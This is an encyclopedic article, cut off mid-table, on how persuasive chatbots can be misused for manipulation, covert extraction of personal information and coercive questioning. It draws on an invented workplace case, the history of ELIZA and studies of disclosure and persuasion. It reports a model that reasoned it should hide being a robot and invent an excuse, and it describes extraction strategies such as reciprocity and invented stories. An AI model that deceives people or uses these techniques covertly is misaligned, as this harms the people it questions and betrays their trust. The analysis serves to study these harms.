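# Misuse of persuasive conversational AI for manipulation and coercive questioning

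## How support, persuasion, manipulation and coercion differ, and why one chatbot can do all four

Conversational AI, commonly called a chatbot, is software that converses in ordinary language through text, voice or an on-screen character. Most chatbots today run on large language models, and people use them for company, advice and comfort as well as for work. The abilities that help a chatbot comfort someone, such as replying attentively and asking well-chosen questions, also help it draw out secrets, steer decisions and wear down resistance. Such misuse ranges from a shopping assistant that exploits a customer's loneliness to the automated questioning of a prisoner.

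An invented case shows how easily a chatbot can go from support to manipulation. A logistics company gives its staff a wellbeing chatbot. Late one evening an employee, Dana, tells it that she has stopped sleeping and dreads going to work. The chatbot asks what the dread is like, suggests a way to settle down for the night and tells her how to book a counsellor. A month later the company suspects that someone on Dana's team has passed safety records to a journalist. A manager rewrites the chatbot's instructions to make it find out what each team member knows without revealing that purpose. Dana notices no change, because the chatbot has the same name and gentle manner. It asks whether she is sleeping better, and then whether there is something at work that she hasn't been able to tell anyone.

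The second conversation is elicitation, which means getting information from someone through conversation without revealing that this is the goal. The manager needed no new software for it and wrote no code.

### What produces the conversation

A language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. To turn the model into a chatbot, software gives it one long document. The document begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the person chatting usually never sees. Any notes saved from earlier conversations come next, followed by the current conversation up to the latest message. The model continues the document, and the software displays the continuation as the chatbot's reply. When Dana answers,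 the software adds her words to the end and runs the model again.

In the usual design, the model retains nothing about Dana between runs. The chatbot appears to remember her because the software stores text and puts it back into the document when it seems relevant. Whoever controls the top of the document can change the purpose of the whole conversation in a few sentences, and the chatbot will sound as fluent and warm as before, because those qualities come from the model. Whoever controls the stored text can also take what Dana confided for one purpose and use it for another.

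The provider is the company that made the model. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the chatbot and sets its instructions, in this case Dana's employer. The target is the person the chatbot is set up to question, persuade or pressure. One company can be both provider and operator, as when a developer sells its own companion app. The provider's training may lead the model to refuse an operator's instruction, but Dana cannot tell from the chat which instructions the model has received.

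### Four kinds of influence

Support is help that serves the person's own interests. It often involves persuasion, which in its broad sense means changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, by fair means or unfair. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, calls the fair kind rational persuasion, which is influence that appeals to a person's reason, chiefly by giving reasons. The study regards it as generally unproblematic, though good reasons can still lead someone into harm. There is also an argument that some choices, such as whether to become a parent, change the chooser so deeply that even a well-reasoned push intrudes on something people have a right to find out for themselves.

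Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Gabriel and colleagues treat deception and exploitation as separate categories, though they acknowledge some overlap. The broader definition suits chatbots better because they can combine all of these in a single reply. One of their examples is an online casino that identifies vulnerable players by signs of gambling addiction and offers them free bets when they seem about to leave. Another is a fitness assistant, trained to keep people engaged, that withholds the risks of overtraining and exploits users' worries about their bodies until they injure themselves. A badly chosen training goal can cause this without anyone at the company intending harm, so a manipulative chatbot does not necessarily have a malicious operator.

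Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator treats a person "like a machine whose levers can be pushed and pulled". The levers are beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has settings that fit the facts. Fear should match the danger, guilt should match the wrong done, and trust should match how trustworthy the other party is. On this view, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from what the manipulator believes is its proper setting. Daniel Susser and colleagues, writing about online technology, instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Michael Klenk has objected that there are counterexamples. Guilt-tripping seems to be one, since people often recognize it and give in anyway. Gabriel and colleagues say that hiddenness is common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. That seems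 right, and it means that telling people they are being influenced does not automatically make the influence fair.

Coercion is influence by threat or pressure that leaves a person, in the philosopher Allen Wood's phrase, "no acceptable alternative" to complying. People under coercion generally know what is happening to them, unlike many victims of deception. A text chatbot cannot use physical force, but Gabriel and colleagues point out that it can make threats and take part in blackmail, and that a threat carries more weight when the party behind it has much more power than the target. They concede that the boundary of coercion is vague, because many threats fall between those a person can plainly resist and those they plainly cannot.

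### The definitions applied to three exchanges

Suppose first that Dana tells the chatbot she made a loading error and asks whether to own up. The chatbot replies that the company's written policy is lenient towards early reports, that a driver could get hurt if the error isn't corrected, and that she could speak to her union before deciding. If all of this is true, the exchange is rational persuasion, because Dana can check each reason and weigh it. If the company has no such policy, the same reply is deception. It still looks like reasoning, but one of the reasons Dana is weighing is false, and she couldn't tell that from the conversation alone.

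In the second exchange, the chatbot tells Dana that her messages about panic attacks will go to the personnel department unless she names the colleague who spoke to the journalist. This is coercion if she believes the threat and cannot accept the consequence, which might be losing her job. Whether the company would really carry out the threat makes little difference. If she has another job offer and does not care who reads the messages, the same threat is only attempted coercion, because refusing to name the colleague is an acceptable option for her.

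The third exchange is harder to classify. The chatbot accurately recalls that Dana once wrote that keeping things to herself was making her ill. It suggests that talking might bring some relief and asks what happened with the safety records. The chatbot doesn't lie or threaten, and a good counsellor might say much the same, but Dana's answer will go to a manager who is looking for someone to dismiss.

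On the hidden-influence account, this is manipulation because the purpose is concealed. It is also manipulation on Noggle's account, because the chatbot encourages trust that the company knows is misplaced. If Dana had accepted a notice when she joined saying that the company may read conversations during an investigation, the purpose would no longer be strictly secret, and the two accounts would begin to diverge. For Noggle, much would depend on whether the company expects her to have the notice in mind at eleven at night. Gabriel and colleagues suggest also considering factors such as the influencer's intent, who gains and who loses, and what people normally expect of the relationship. An employee expects a wellbeing service to be on her side, so on balance the notice does not stop the exchange from being manipulative. Reminding her of it when the chatbot asks the question would come much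 closer to doing so.

This kind of concealment can happen without an operator's instructions. Gabriel and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which a chatbot needed a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

### ELIZA and the people who confided in it

The separation between a conversational program and its instructions is as old as the chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum (1966) describes how the program scanned a typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it and put the pieces back together as a reply. Given "I am very unhappy these days", it could match the words "I am" and print a question about how long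 the user had been very unhappy these days, whatever the rest of the sentence meant. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

ELIZA's keywords and rules for a given kind of conversation made up a script, and Weizenbaum stressed that "a script is data", separate from the program. Scripts existed in Welsh and German as well as English. The famous one, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who would reflect a patient's statements back as questions. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that the use of scripts made ELIZA a platform, and never just the simple therapist people remember. A script is much cruder than a system prompt, since it is a list of rules rather than ordinary prose, but it had the same role in the design, because changing it changed the purpose of the conversation.

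Weizenbaum chose therapy as the setting for DOCTOR because the program's ignorance would be less obvious there. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat trip and says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum (1967) wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that the speaker supplies this assumption, and that it maintains the speaker's sense of being heard and understood. One of the main aims of DOCTOR was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant hiding the program's failures to understand. This technique is useful to anyone who wants to draw people out, because an empty reply invites the person to type more, which provides material for the next question.

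According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, students and colleagues who tried ELIZA told it about problems in their lives and relationships, and the feeling of intimacy lasted even after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked. His secretary had watched him build it and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences, Weizenbaum recalled, she turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?"

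That incident is often merged with a second one, which Weizenbaum describes in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a passage reproduced in *And the Word Became Mechanical* (Talbott, 1995). He proposed to rig the system so that he could examine every conversation people had with it, say overnight, and people immediately objected that this amounted to spying on intimate thoughts. He does not name them, and nothing in his account makes the secretary one of them. Like the secretary when she wanted him out of the room, they were objecting to a human reader. ELIZA's users could be relaxed about the program and still be wary of the person behind it, when they were aware of him.

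Weizenbaum concluded that brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Talbott doubts that delusion is the right word. Sentences have always come from minds, so taking them seriously and answering them is a sound habit, and the secretary may not have been asking herself who was speaking. Talbott's reading is more worrying for misuse, because an explanation might dispel a delusion but probably would not break a habit of answering words that seem to be addressed to oneself. That habit operates whether the words come from a kindly programmer or a suspicious employer.

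The inventor's anecdotes from one laboratory are thin evidence about how readily people confide in machines. Newcomers to DOCTOR were also told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, so some of what looked like confiding was people following instructions. The best-known dialogue, in which a young woman complains about her boyfriend, is even less reliable. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, found differing versions of it in the archives, with signs of editing before publication, and they note that later writers have confused this woman with the secretary. Researchers have since run a controlled trial to test whether people give more personal information to a chatbot built to collect it.

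In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum called many of the psychiatrists around him "instant converts" who pressed him to develop the program for treatment, while colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital urged caution. In 1967, one of those colleagues, Gardner Quarton, published with two co-authors an exchange in which a subject reports feeling depressed and the computer asks for more. The subject answers that the feelings usually start on going to work, and the computer again asks for a little more, a question Dana's employer could use unchanged.

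### Luxton's dual-use argument

David Luxton, who works on technology in mental health care at the University of Washington, argued in 2014 that systems designed to detect distress in mental health care could also be used to interrogate prisoners. This is an example of dual use, the capacity of one technology to serve both a beneficial and a harmful purpose. A system that recognises distress in what a person says or does, and adjusts its next reply accordingly, can help an interrogator decide when to press a prisoner just as it can help a clinic decide when to comfort a patient.

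In *Ethical implications of conversational agents in global public health*, Luxton (2020) lists advantages of conversational agents for health care, all of which an interrogation service would also value. Organisations can copy an agent cheaply and offer it at any hour, and it does not tire or burn out. People may feel less anxious discussing private matters with it than with another person. Designers can match its appearance, dialect and mannerisms to a user's background, which helps to establish rapport. Luxton offers these as reasons to use such systems where doctors and nurses are scarce, and they are good reasons.

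The argument establishes that the technology could be used for interrogation, but not whether it would work. A system that recognises that a prisoner is upset cannot necessarily tell whether the prisoner is lying. Patients may feel less anxious talking to a machine, but prisoners might not, because they know who supplied it. The idea was not new in 2014, since a CIA computer program had questioned an alleged agent in 1983.

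Human skill is also dual-use, as a gifted therapist would presumably make a gifted interrogator. But a therapist would have to agree to become an interrogator, and belongs to a profession with rules about doing so. Luxton observes that most makers of health chatbots market them as sources of information or training rather than as substitutes for professionals, so many of the duties that bind a human clinician are not followed. In Dana's case, a human counsellor might have refused to question her, or warned her, but the manager could make the chatbot question her just by editing some text.

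### What the two uses share, and where they part

In Dana's two conversations the techniques are largely the same, and they differ in what they do for her.

| Shared technique | When the chatbot supports Dana | When the chatbot questions her for her employer |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport | She stays long enough to get help | She goes on talking after she would otherwise have grown wary |
| Attention to emotion | Signs of distress lead to comfort or to a counsellor | Signs of distress show which subjects matter to her |
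| Memory | She need not tell her story again | The employer can compare tonight's account with last month's |
| Follow-up questions | They clarify what she needs | They fill the gaps in what the employer knows |

The differences lie mostly outside the dialogue. One is whose goal the conversation serves, which is a matter of degree. Even an honest wellbeing chatbot serves the company if it reduces sick leave, and Dana may still welcome it. The problem arises when her interests conflict with the company's and the chatbot's instructions favour the company.

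Dana consented to talk about her sleep with something that presented itself as a source of help. That consent does not cover an investigation conducted in the same chat, or the use of her stored messages for one. An operator who changes the purpose needs to ask for her consent again.

Freedom to leave also matters. Dana is free to close the app as long as she faces no penalty for it. If the company records who stops using it and treats silence as suspicious, her position is closer to a prisoner's, and the conversation approaches coercive questioning. Coercive questioning means seeking information or a confession by pressuring someone who cannot freely refuse or leave. The chatbot's manner can remain gentle throughout, so an outsider often cannot tell from a transcript alone whether a conversation was support or interrogation. They would also need to see the system prompt and find out who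 received the answers and what would have happened to Dana if she had said nothing.

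## How a chatbot gets people to reveal private information

A chatbot that draws out private information usually gives something first, such as an answer or a kind word, and then asks something personal. When the person replies, it validates the reply, perhaps by saying that anyone would feel that way, and asks a slightly more personal question. It then repeats the process. Dana's chatbot did this when it asked about her sleep before asking about her work.

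Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) give an example from their trial in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. A participant wanted honeymoon advice from a chatbot that had hidden instructions to collect personal information. The chatbot asked how the couple had met and whether they were planning a wedding soon. The participant replied that they had met at 16 and slowly grown closer, and that the family would be joining them at the beach in August. Although neither question was about the participant's mother, the participant added that she had been against the relationship and still was.

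The sequence works partly because each of the chatbot's questions would be normal in an honest conversation. In an experiment in China, people often told themselves that a chatbot asked personal questions because it needed the answers to advise them well (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025, *Power of Words*). When the chatbot validates what people have shared, they worry less about having said too much. The deeper question then builds on something the person has already volunteered, so declining to answer can feel like breaking off a conversation that was going well.

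The psychologists Altman and Taylor described this progression between people in 1973. Their social penetration theory holds that relationships grow as people tell each other about more subjects (breadth) and more intimate ones (depth). *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites an analysis of 1,656 recorded conversations that typically moved from small talk to personal themes. Nods and murmurs of attention peaked just before the subject changed. In a text chat, a sentence acknowledging the user's last answer probably has much the same effect.

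### Reciprocity

People tend to share private information with someone who has confided in them, which psychologists call reciprocity. A chatbot can use this tendency by inventing personal details about itself or telling stories about other people.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied 492 students at German universities, who each spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers with an unseen partner. Some partners were real students, and others were fictional students whose answers came from PaLM 2, an older Google model. When the questions were emotional and participants believed that every partner was human, the fictional students used a larger share of their words to talk about themselves, their feelings and other people than the real students did. Participants who read the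 fictional students' answers also used slightly more such words.

The link was weak, with a partner's openness accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in how open participants were. But the partners' answers were all written in advance, so no partner could react to what a participant wrote. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of a partner's disclosures, whereas a real chatbot can both disclose things and respond attentively to what the user says.

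Other findings conflict on how people respond when a chatbot confides in them. *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* cites evidence that people answer a chatbot's emotional confidences with deeper ones of their own, while *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites research in which even deep, reciprocal confidences from a chatbot produced no intimacy. Some people find it absurd for a machine to have a past. A chatbot can offer validation and attention without claiming a past, so these may be safer tools for an operator who wants people to talk.

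### Anonymity and the absence of a judge

People may also talk to a chatbot because they feel nobody is judging them. A 27-year-old South African man interviewed for *Using a Digital Parenting Intervention to Prevent Intimate Partner Violence* said of a parenting chatbot that "it's better talking to a computer because it won't judge you".

*It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, describes a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes down the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will open the envelope later. The thought of someone judging the answer as they give it seems to inhibit them. Similarly, no one is there to react when a user confesses something to a chatbot, but the operator, or eventually a court, may read the log.

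In 2014 Gratch, Lucas and their colleagues at the University of Southern California tested this idea with an animated interviewer. It began with easy questions, moved on to symptoms of distress and finished with something cheerful, nodding and offering sympathy along the way. The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was a computer program, and the rest that a colleague in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Separately, they varied who was really in control, so some people who thought they were alone with a machine had a human operator.

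Participants who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person controlled it (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also made less effort to give a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person or a program was actually in control made no difference to either score. Someone misusing a chatbot can exploit this, because people feel safer when they think no one is watching, even if someone is.

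The experiment is weaker evidence about disclosure itself, because the researchers relied on questionnaires about how people felt and did not measure how much anyone disclosed. They also dropped more than a third of the 239 people they recruited, including those who hadn't believed what they were told about the interviewer. Medical Xpress (2014) reports the team's less subjective finding that people showed sadness more intensely when they thought only a computer was present. The US Army and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the American military's research agency, paid for the work, which the researchers hoped would help people with post-traumatic stress.

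In other comparisons, people said more to human listeners. Faust and Artstein's *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers* found that participants in screening interviews for distress said substantially less to an animated character than to a human interviewer. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites an earlier experiment in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot.

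*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) is the newest evidence against the idea that people open up more to machines. In the study, 373 people imagined a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor by text was not statistically significant. It is also harder to interpret because many of the people assigned to the doctor by text seem to have thought they were looking at a machine. Another limitation is that no participant had a real conversation or a real symptom to hide.

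Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as crime and personal finances with an AI interviewer as with a human one. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) describes research in which more conversational chatbots drew out more personal information, though people also made their answers sound slightly more respectable, perhaps to impress a friendly interviewer.

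Talking to a machine seems to reduce people's fear of being judged, but they don't reliably reveal more to it than they would to a human. How much they reveal probably depends largely on who they think will receive the answers. Answering a stranger's survey has few consequences, but admitting to hallucinations could affect a patient for years.

### A trial of chatbots built to collect personal information

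Zhan and colleagues, at King's College London and the Universitat Politècnica de València, asked a more pointed question: what happens when the operator wants the information and doesn't tell the user? They wrote four sets of instructions and ran each on three freely available language models, which made twelve chatbots. Two of the models were small, Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The third was the much larger 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

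The benign version of the chatbot simply chatted. The direct version openly asked for personal information at every turn. The user-benefit version dealt with the person's request before asking for personal information, on the theory that people will trade privacy for something useful. The reciprocal version did the same but added empathy, acceptance of the person's feelings, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality, which would be lies if they came from a real attacker.

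The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Six hundred people completed the survey, and 502 remained after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the chatbots, with 40 to 45 for each. Participants could talk about anything, and knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. Afterwards, they rated the conversation, and the researchers explained the study's full purpose and let them withdraw their data.

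To measure disclosure, the researchers used software that searched the conversations for 103 categories of personal information, from names to credit card numbers, and counted every item it found. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results closely matched the software's.

| Version | Personal items collected | How participants saw it | Share of the 40 people with verified false details |
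|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Few concerns | 7.5% (3 people) |
| Direct | The most, level with user-benefit | Asked too much, high privacy risk | 40% (16 people) |
| User-benefit | The most, level with direct | Asked too much, high privacy risk | 42.5% (17 people) |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct or user-benefit, far more than benign | Lower risk than direct or user-benefit, as trustworthy as benign | 10% (4 people) |

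Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the "clear winner" among the strategies, although the reciprocal version collected significantly less information than the direct and user-benefit versions. Its advantage was that people didn't mind it and seem to have told it the truth. The researchers had expected the user-benefit version to collect the most, but it did no better than the direct one. One likely reason is that the direct version, though not instructed to, dealt with the person's request before asking for personal data in about 54 per cent of its conversations.

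Participants' comments help explain the difference. They expressed discomfort with the questions in about a third of the conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the user-benefit version. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one person wrote. Another asked the user-benefit version for advice about changing jobs, and it asked for a name and age. The reciprocal version asked for personal data about as often, but its questions stayed close to what the person had raised, and none of its users reported discomfort. A few objected that its stories about other people were inauthentic, and one told it, "You're just an AI," but none complained about its supportive manner.

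The number of items disclosed may understate what the reciprocal version obtained. Someone who gives their age, gender, country and job has disclosed four items. The participant who told the reciprocal version about their disapproving mother may not have disclosed many more, but that story would be far more useful to anyone trying to pressure a family.

### How many of the answers were false

After the conversation, participants said whether they had given the chatbot false information. The researchers took 70 who said they had and 70 who said they hadn't, and compared what they had told the chatbot with details Prolific already held, such as age and country. Among those they could check, 40 of the 41 who admitted lying had lied, and 17 of the 20 who claimed to be truthful had told the truth. So people were mostly honest about whether they had lied.

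The last column of the table shows how those 40 confirmed cases were divided among the four versions. The 40 per cent for the direct version is its share of those cases, not the share of its users who lied. The column probably also exaggerates the contrast between versions, because when a chatbot collects fewer facts, researchers have fewer chances to catch a false one.

The participants' own reports are consistent with this, however. They were significantly more likely to admit giving false or incomplete details to the direct and user-benefit versions than to the reciprocal one, and no more likely to admit it with the reciprocal version than with the benign one. Some who talked to the pushier versions did so openly. One gave a first name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons", and others gave an age range or said only that they came from a small city.

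An operator's best choice therefore depends on the purpose. Someone collecting marketing profiles in bulk might tolerate many invented names, but an employer trying to identify a source needs true answers and a target who doesn't become suspicious.

### The comparison with a form

The researchers also gave 50 new people an ordinary form that invited them to share personal details in return for a more personalised chatbot. Only 12 (24 per cent) entered anything. Four people gave false information, including all three who completed every field. By contrast, with the largest model, 39 of the 40 people who talked to the user-benefit version disclosed something personal, as did 40 of the 43 who talked to the reciprocal version. These two groups answered 84 and 88 per cent of the chatbots' personal questions, respectively.

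The gap is striking, but the comparison between chatbots and forms is not entirely fair. The researchers picked the two chatbots that had collected the most personal information, and they recruited the people who saw the form separately. The form also told people that every answer was optional and gave them a button to continue without sharing anything. People talking to a chatbot could ignore its questions too, but they had to realize this themselves and ignore each new question as it came. Part of the gap probably comes from how clearly the form let people opt out.

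Much of the difference in what the chatbots collected also comes from how much they asked. The benign version offered the same privacy from other people as the malicious ones but collected almost nothing, because it hardly asked in most conversations. More than 90 per cent of people who talked to the malicious versions disclosed something, including many who thought the questions excessive.

### How far the trial's results extend

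Participants in the trial most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They revealed health conditions and income less often. Because they risked little, the results are weak evidence of how readily someone would give up a secret that could lose them a job.

The participants were also unusual in that each had completed at least 500 paid tasks on Prolific, so answering a stranger's questions was routine for them. Some may have trusted the chatbot because a university was running the study. But many lied to the chatbot about details that Prolific already held and could share with the researchers, which suggests that they reacted to the chatbot much as they would outside a study.

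All three models are small or old by current standards. The larger Llama collected significantly more personal data than the two smaller models. Mistral asked for personal data in the first two or three exchanges, then drifted into just answering questions. A newer model would probably stick to its instructions better, but that might not be enough to get more information from people. The larger Llama annoyed some people by asking several questions at once, and more participants thought it asked for too much. The researchers compared their models with GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, but they used invented messages, so the trial didn't measure how much a commercial chatbot would get from real people.

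Each person in the trial had one conversation, whereas conversations with a companion app or a romance scammer can go on for months. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions for one group, a profile drawn from a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third. Feelings of closeness depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation, but the chatbot given session summaries drew out more opinions and personal experiences. During a pilot, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, and they changed its instructions to stop this.

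The experiment suggests that familiarity with a chatbot would help an operator get private information from people even if the chatbot remembered nothing, and that memory would lead people to share more. The chatbots were not set up to extract this information, so the experiment doesn't show how much a malicious one would obtain in a week.

### Seeking a particular piece of information

A chatbot that can obtain a chosen fact is more worrying than one that gathers whatever people happen to reveal. Zhang and colleagues tested chatbots designed to seek specific information on 84 adults in China, most of them young and from technical backgrounds. The chatbots helped with everyday questions about study, work and life while covertly seeking one type of information, such as financial or medical details. The comparison chatbot had the same hidden aim and was as careful to avoid suspicion, but used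 none of the manipulative strategies that the researchers were testing.

With those strategies, the chatbots obtained at least one item of the chosen type in 61.7 per cent of conversations. The researchers give the comparison chatbot's rate as 20.2 per cent in one place and 32.7 per cent in another, so their headline claim that manipulation tripled the success rate is uncertain. The most successful version, which adapted its approach to each person, reached 73.3 per cent, more than double the higher comparison figure.

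Targeting a particular type of information made the biggest difference for details people use to prove their identity. The chatbots obtained these in 43.7 per cent of conversations in which they sought them, and never when they had no particular target. One participant who wanted help managing time before exams gave a phone number. Another recognised the danger when a chatbot sought a personal ID number, and didn't provide it.

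Participants rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy than the comparison chatbot, which fits what Zhan and colleagues found with the reciprocal version. A target's good opinion of a chatbot is therefore no evidence that it is harmless. The researchers did not check whether the answers were true, though participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. The percentages for particular kinds of information are rough because the study had only 84 people spread over many conditions.

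### Undercover personas sold to police

Police in the United States have already paid for AI that covertly draws information out of people. 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, which relied on dozens of public records requests, describes Overwatch, a product of the New York company Massive Blue. Departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The software uses fake personas to talk to suspects by text message and on social media. Its intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, "college protesters", and political activists described in the documents as radicalised. The Marshall Project (2025), which dates the reporting to April 2025, cites Overwatch as an example of how AI is changing the way police engage with suspects.

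Massive Blue gives its personas details that help build rapport. Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* describes one of them, Jason, as a shy bilingual teenager whose parents are from Ecuador and who likes anime, comic books and hiking. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* reports that the software first scans social media for possible suspects and then adopts a persona, which may be a child, a pimp or an escort.

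The target of a persona like Jason thinks a person is reading every message, so the persona loses any advantage that comes from being a machine. It benefits instead because people engage more readily with other people. When Kleinert and colleagues told participants that their partner was an AI, the participants felt less close to it and wrote shorter answers (about 182 words in total, compared with 198), although those answers were no less personal. Concealing that the partner is a machine might therefore help to keep a conversation going. A suspect would also be unlikely to confide in a chatbot that said it worked for the police.

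As of the summer of 2024, the technology had not led to any known arrests, 404 Media reported. Criminal Legal News adds that the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, reported none after six months. These are weak results for a product sold as a way to catch traffickers, but arrests are a poor measure of how much people reveal. A student who chats with an invented protester about meetings and friends could tell the police a great deal without giving them grounds to arrest anyone. Malwarebytes points out that both the company and the police departments kept the details secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many people answered the personas or what they said.

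## How a chatbot changes what people believe and choose

An operator who wants someone to buy a product, drop a complaint or distrust a colleague needs the chatbot to change that person's mind as well as get them talking. Studies of this kind of influence have included far more people than studies of disclosure, and in most of them researchers tried to shift political opinions.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

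Most of the experiments share a design. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposal to raise a tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign some to a chatbot instructed to argue for the proposal, and others (the control group) to one that discusses something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 45. The group that hears the arguments ends at 57 and the control group at 47. The first group rises by 12 percentage points, but the control group rises by 2 without hearing any arguments, so the effect is the 10-point gap between the two final averages.

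An effect of 10 points on this scale is an average. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of people may have moved by 50 while the rest stayed put, so it does not mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides. When the outcome is an action, such as signing a petition, a 10-point effect means that 10 more people in every hundred took it.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest project of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41 per cent further than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

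Bigger models were only modestly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. The training developers do afterwards mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. An operator without much money could do the same, using a model that lacks the safeguards large companies build into theirs.

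Chatbots persuaded people mostly with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. A chatbot told to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

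The claims became less accurate as their number grew. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Falsehood doesn't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to make up evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive. A model asked for more evidence may run out of true claims to make. Whatever the reason for the errors, a person can hardly check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation.

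### Whether personal data helps

Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that a chatbot will be most dangerous when it knows its target. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 900 people took part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

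GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2 per cent higher odds of moving people towards its side than a human opponent without them. This means that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4 without the facts did not differ significantly from a human opponent.

In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in the paper. The difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it was not statistically significant. The paper had originally said that personal data makes AI more persuasive, and readers often took the result as proof of this. The debates show that GPT-4 with personal data outperformed ordinary people, but how much the data contributed is uncertain.

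Hackenburg and colleagues had far more participants and found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. No method added more than a point, even when the model could read the person's own explanation of their view. By contrast, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological traits could influence their attitudes and intentions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, suggests that it is more useful to ask which kind of personalisation works than whether it works at all.

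That question matters for chatbots that people confide in. The personal data in these experiments were mostly demographic details, personality scores and political views. None of the experiments tested what a chatbot could do with months of someone's confidences, such as Dana's remark that keeping things to herself was making her ill. Knowing someone's age and party may add little to an argument about taxes, but that is weak evidence about how much knowing their fears would help someone frighten them.

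### Chatbots against paid and expert persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with human persuaders. The humans were paid for success, because outperforming people who have no reason to try would show little. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some were assigned a human persuader and others Claude, and on each question the persuader tried to steer them towards either the right answer or the wrong one.

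| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct answers when steered towards the right one | Correct answers when steered towards the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% (no steering) | 70.2% (no steering) |
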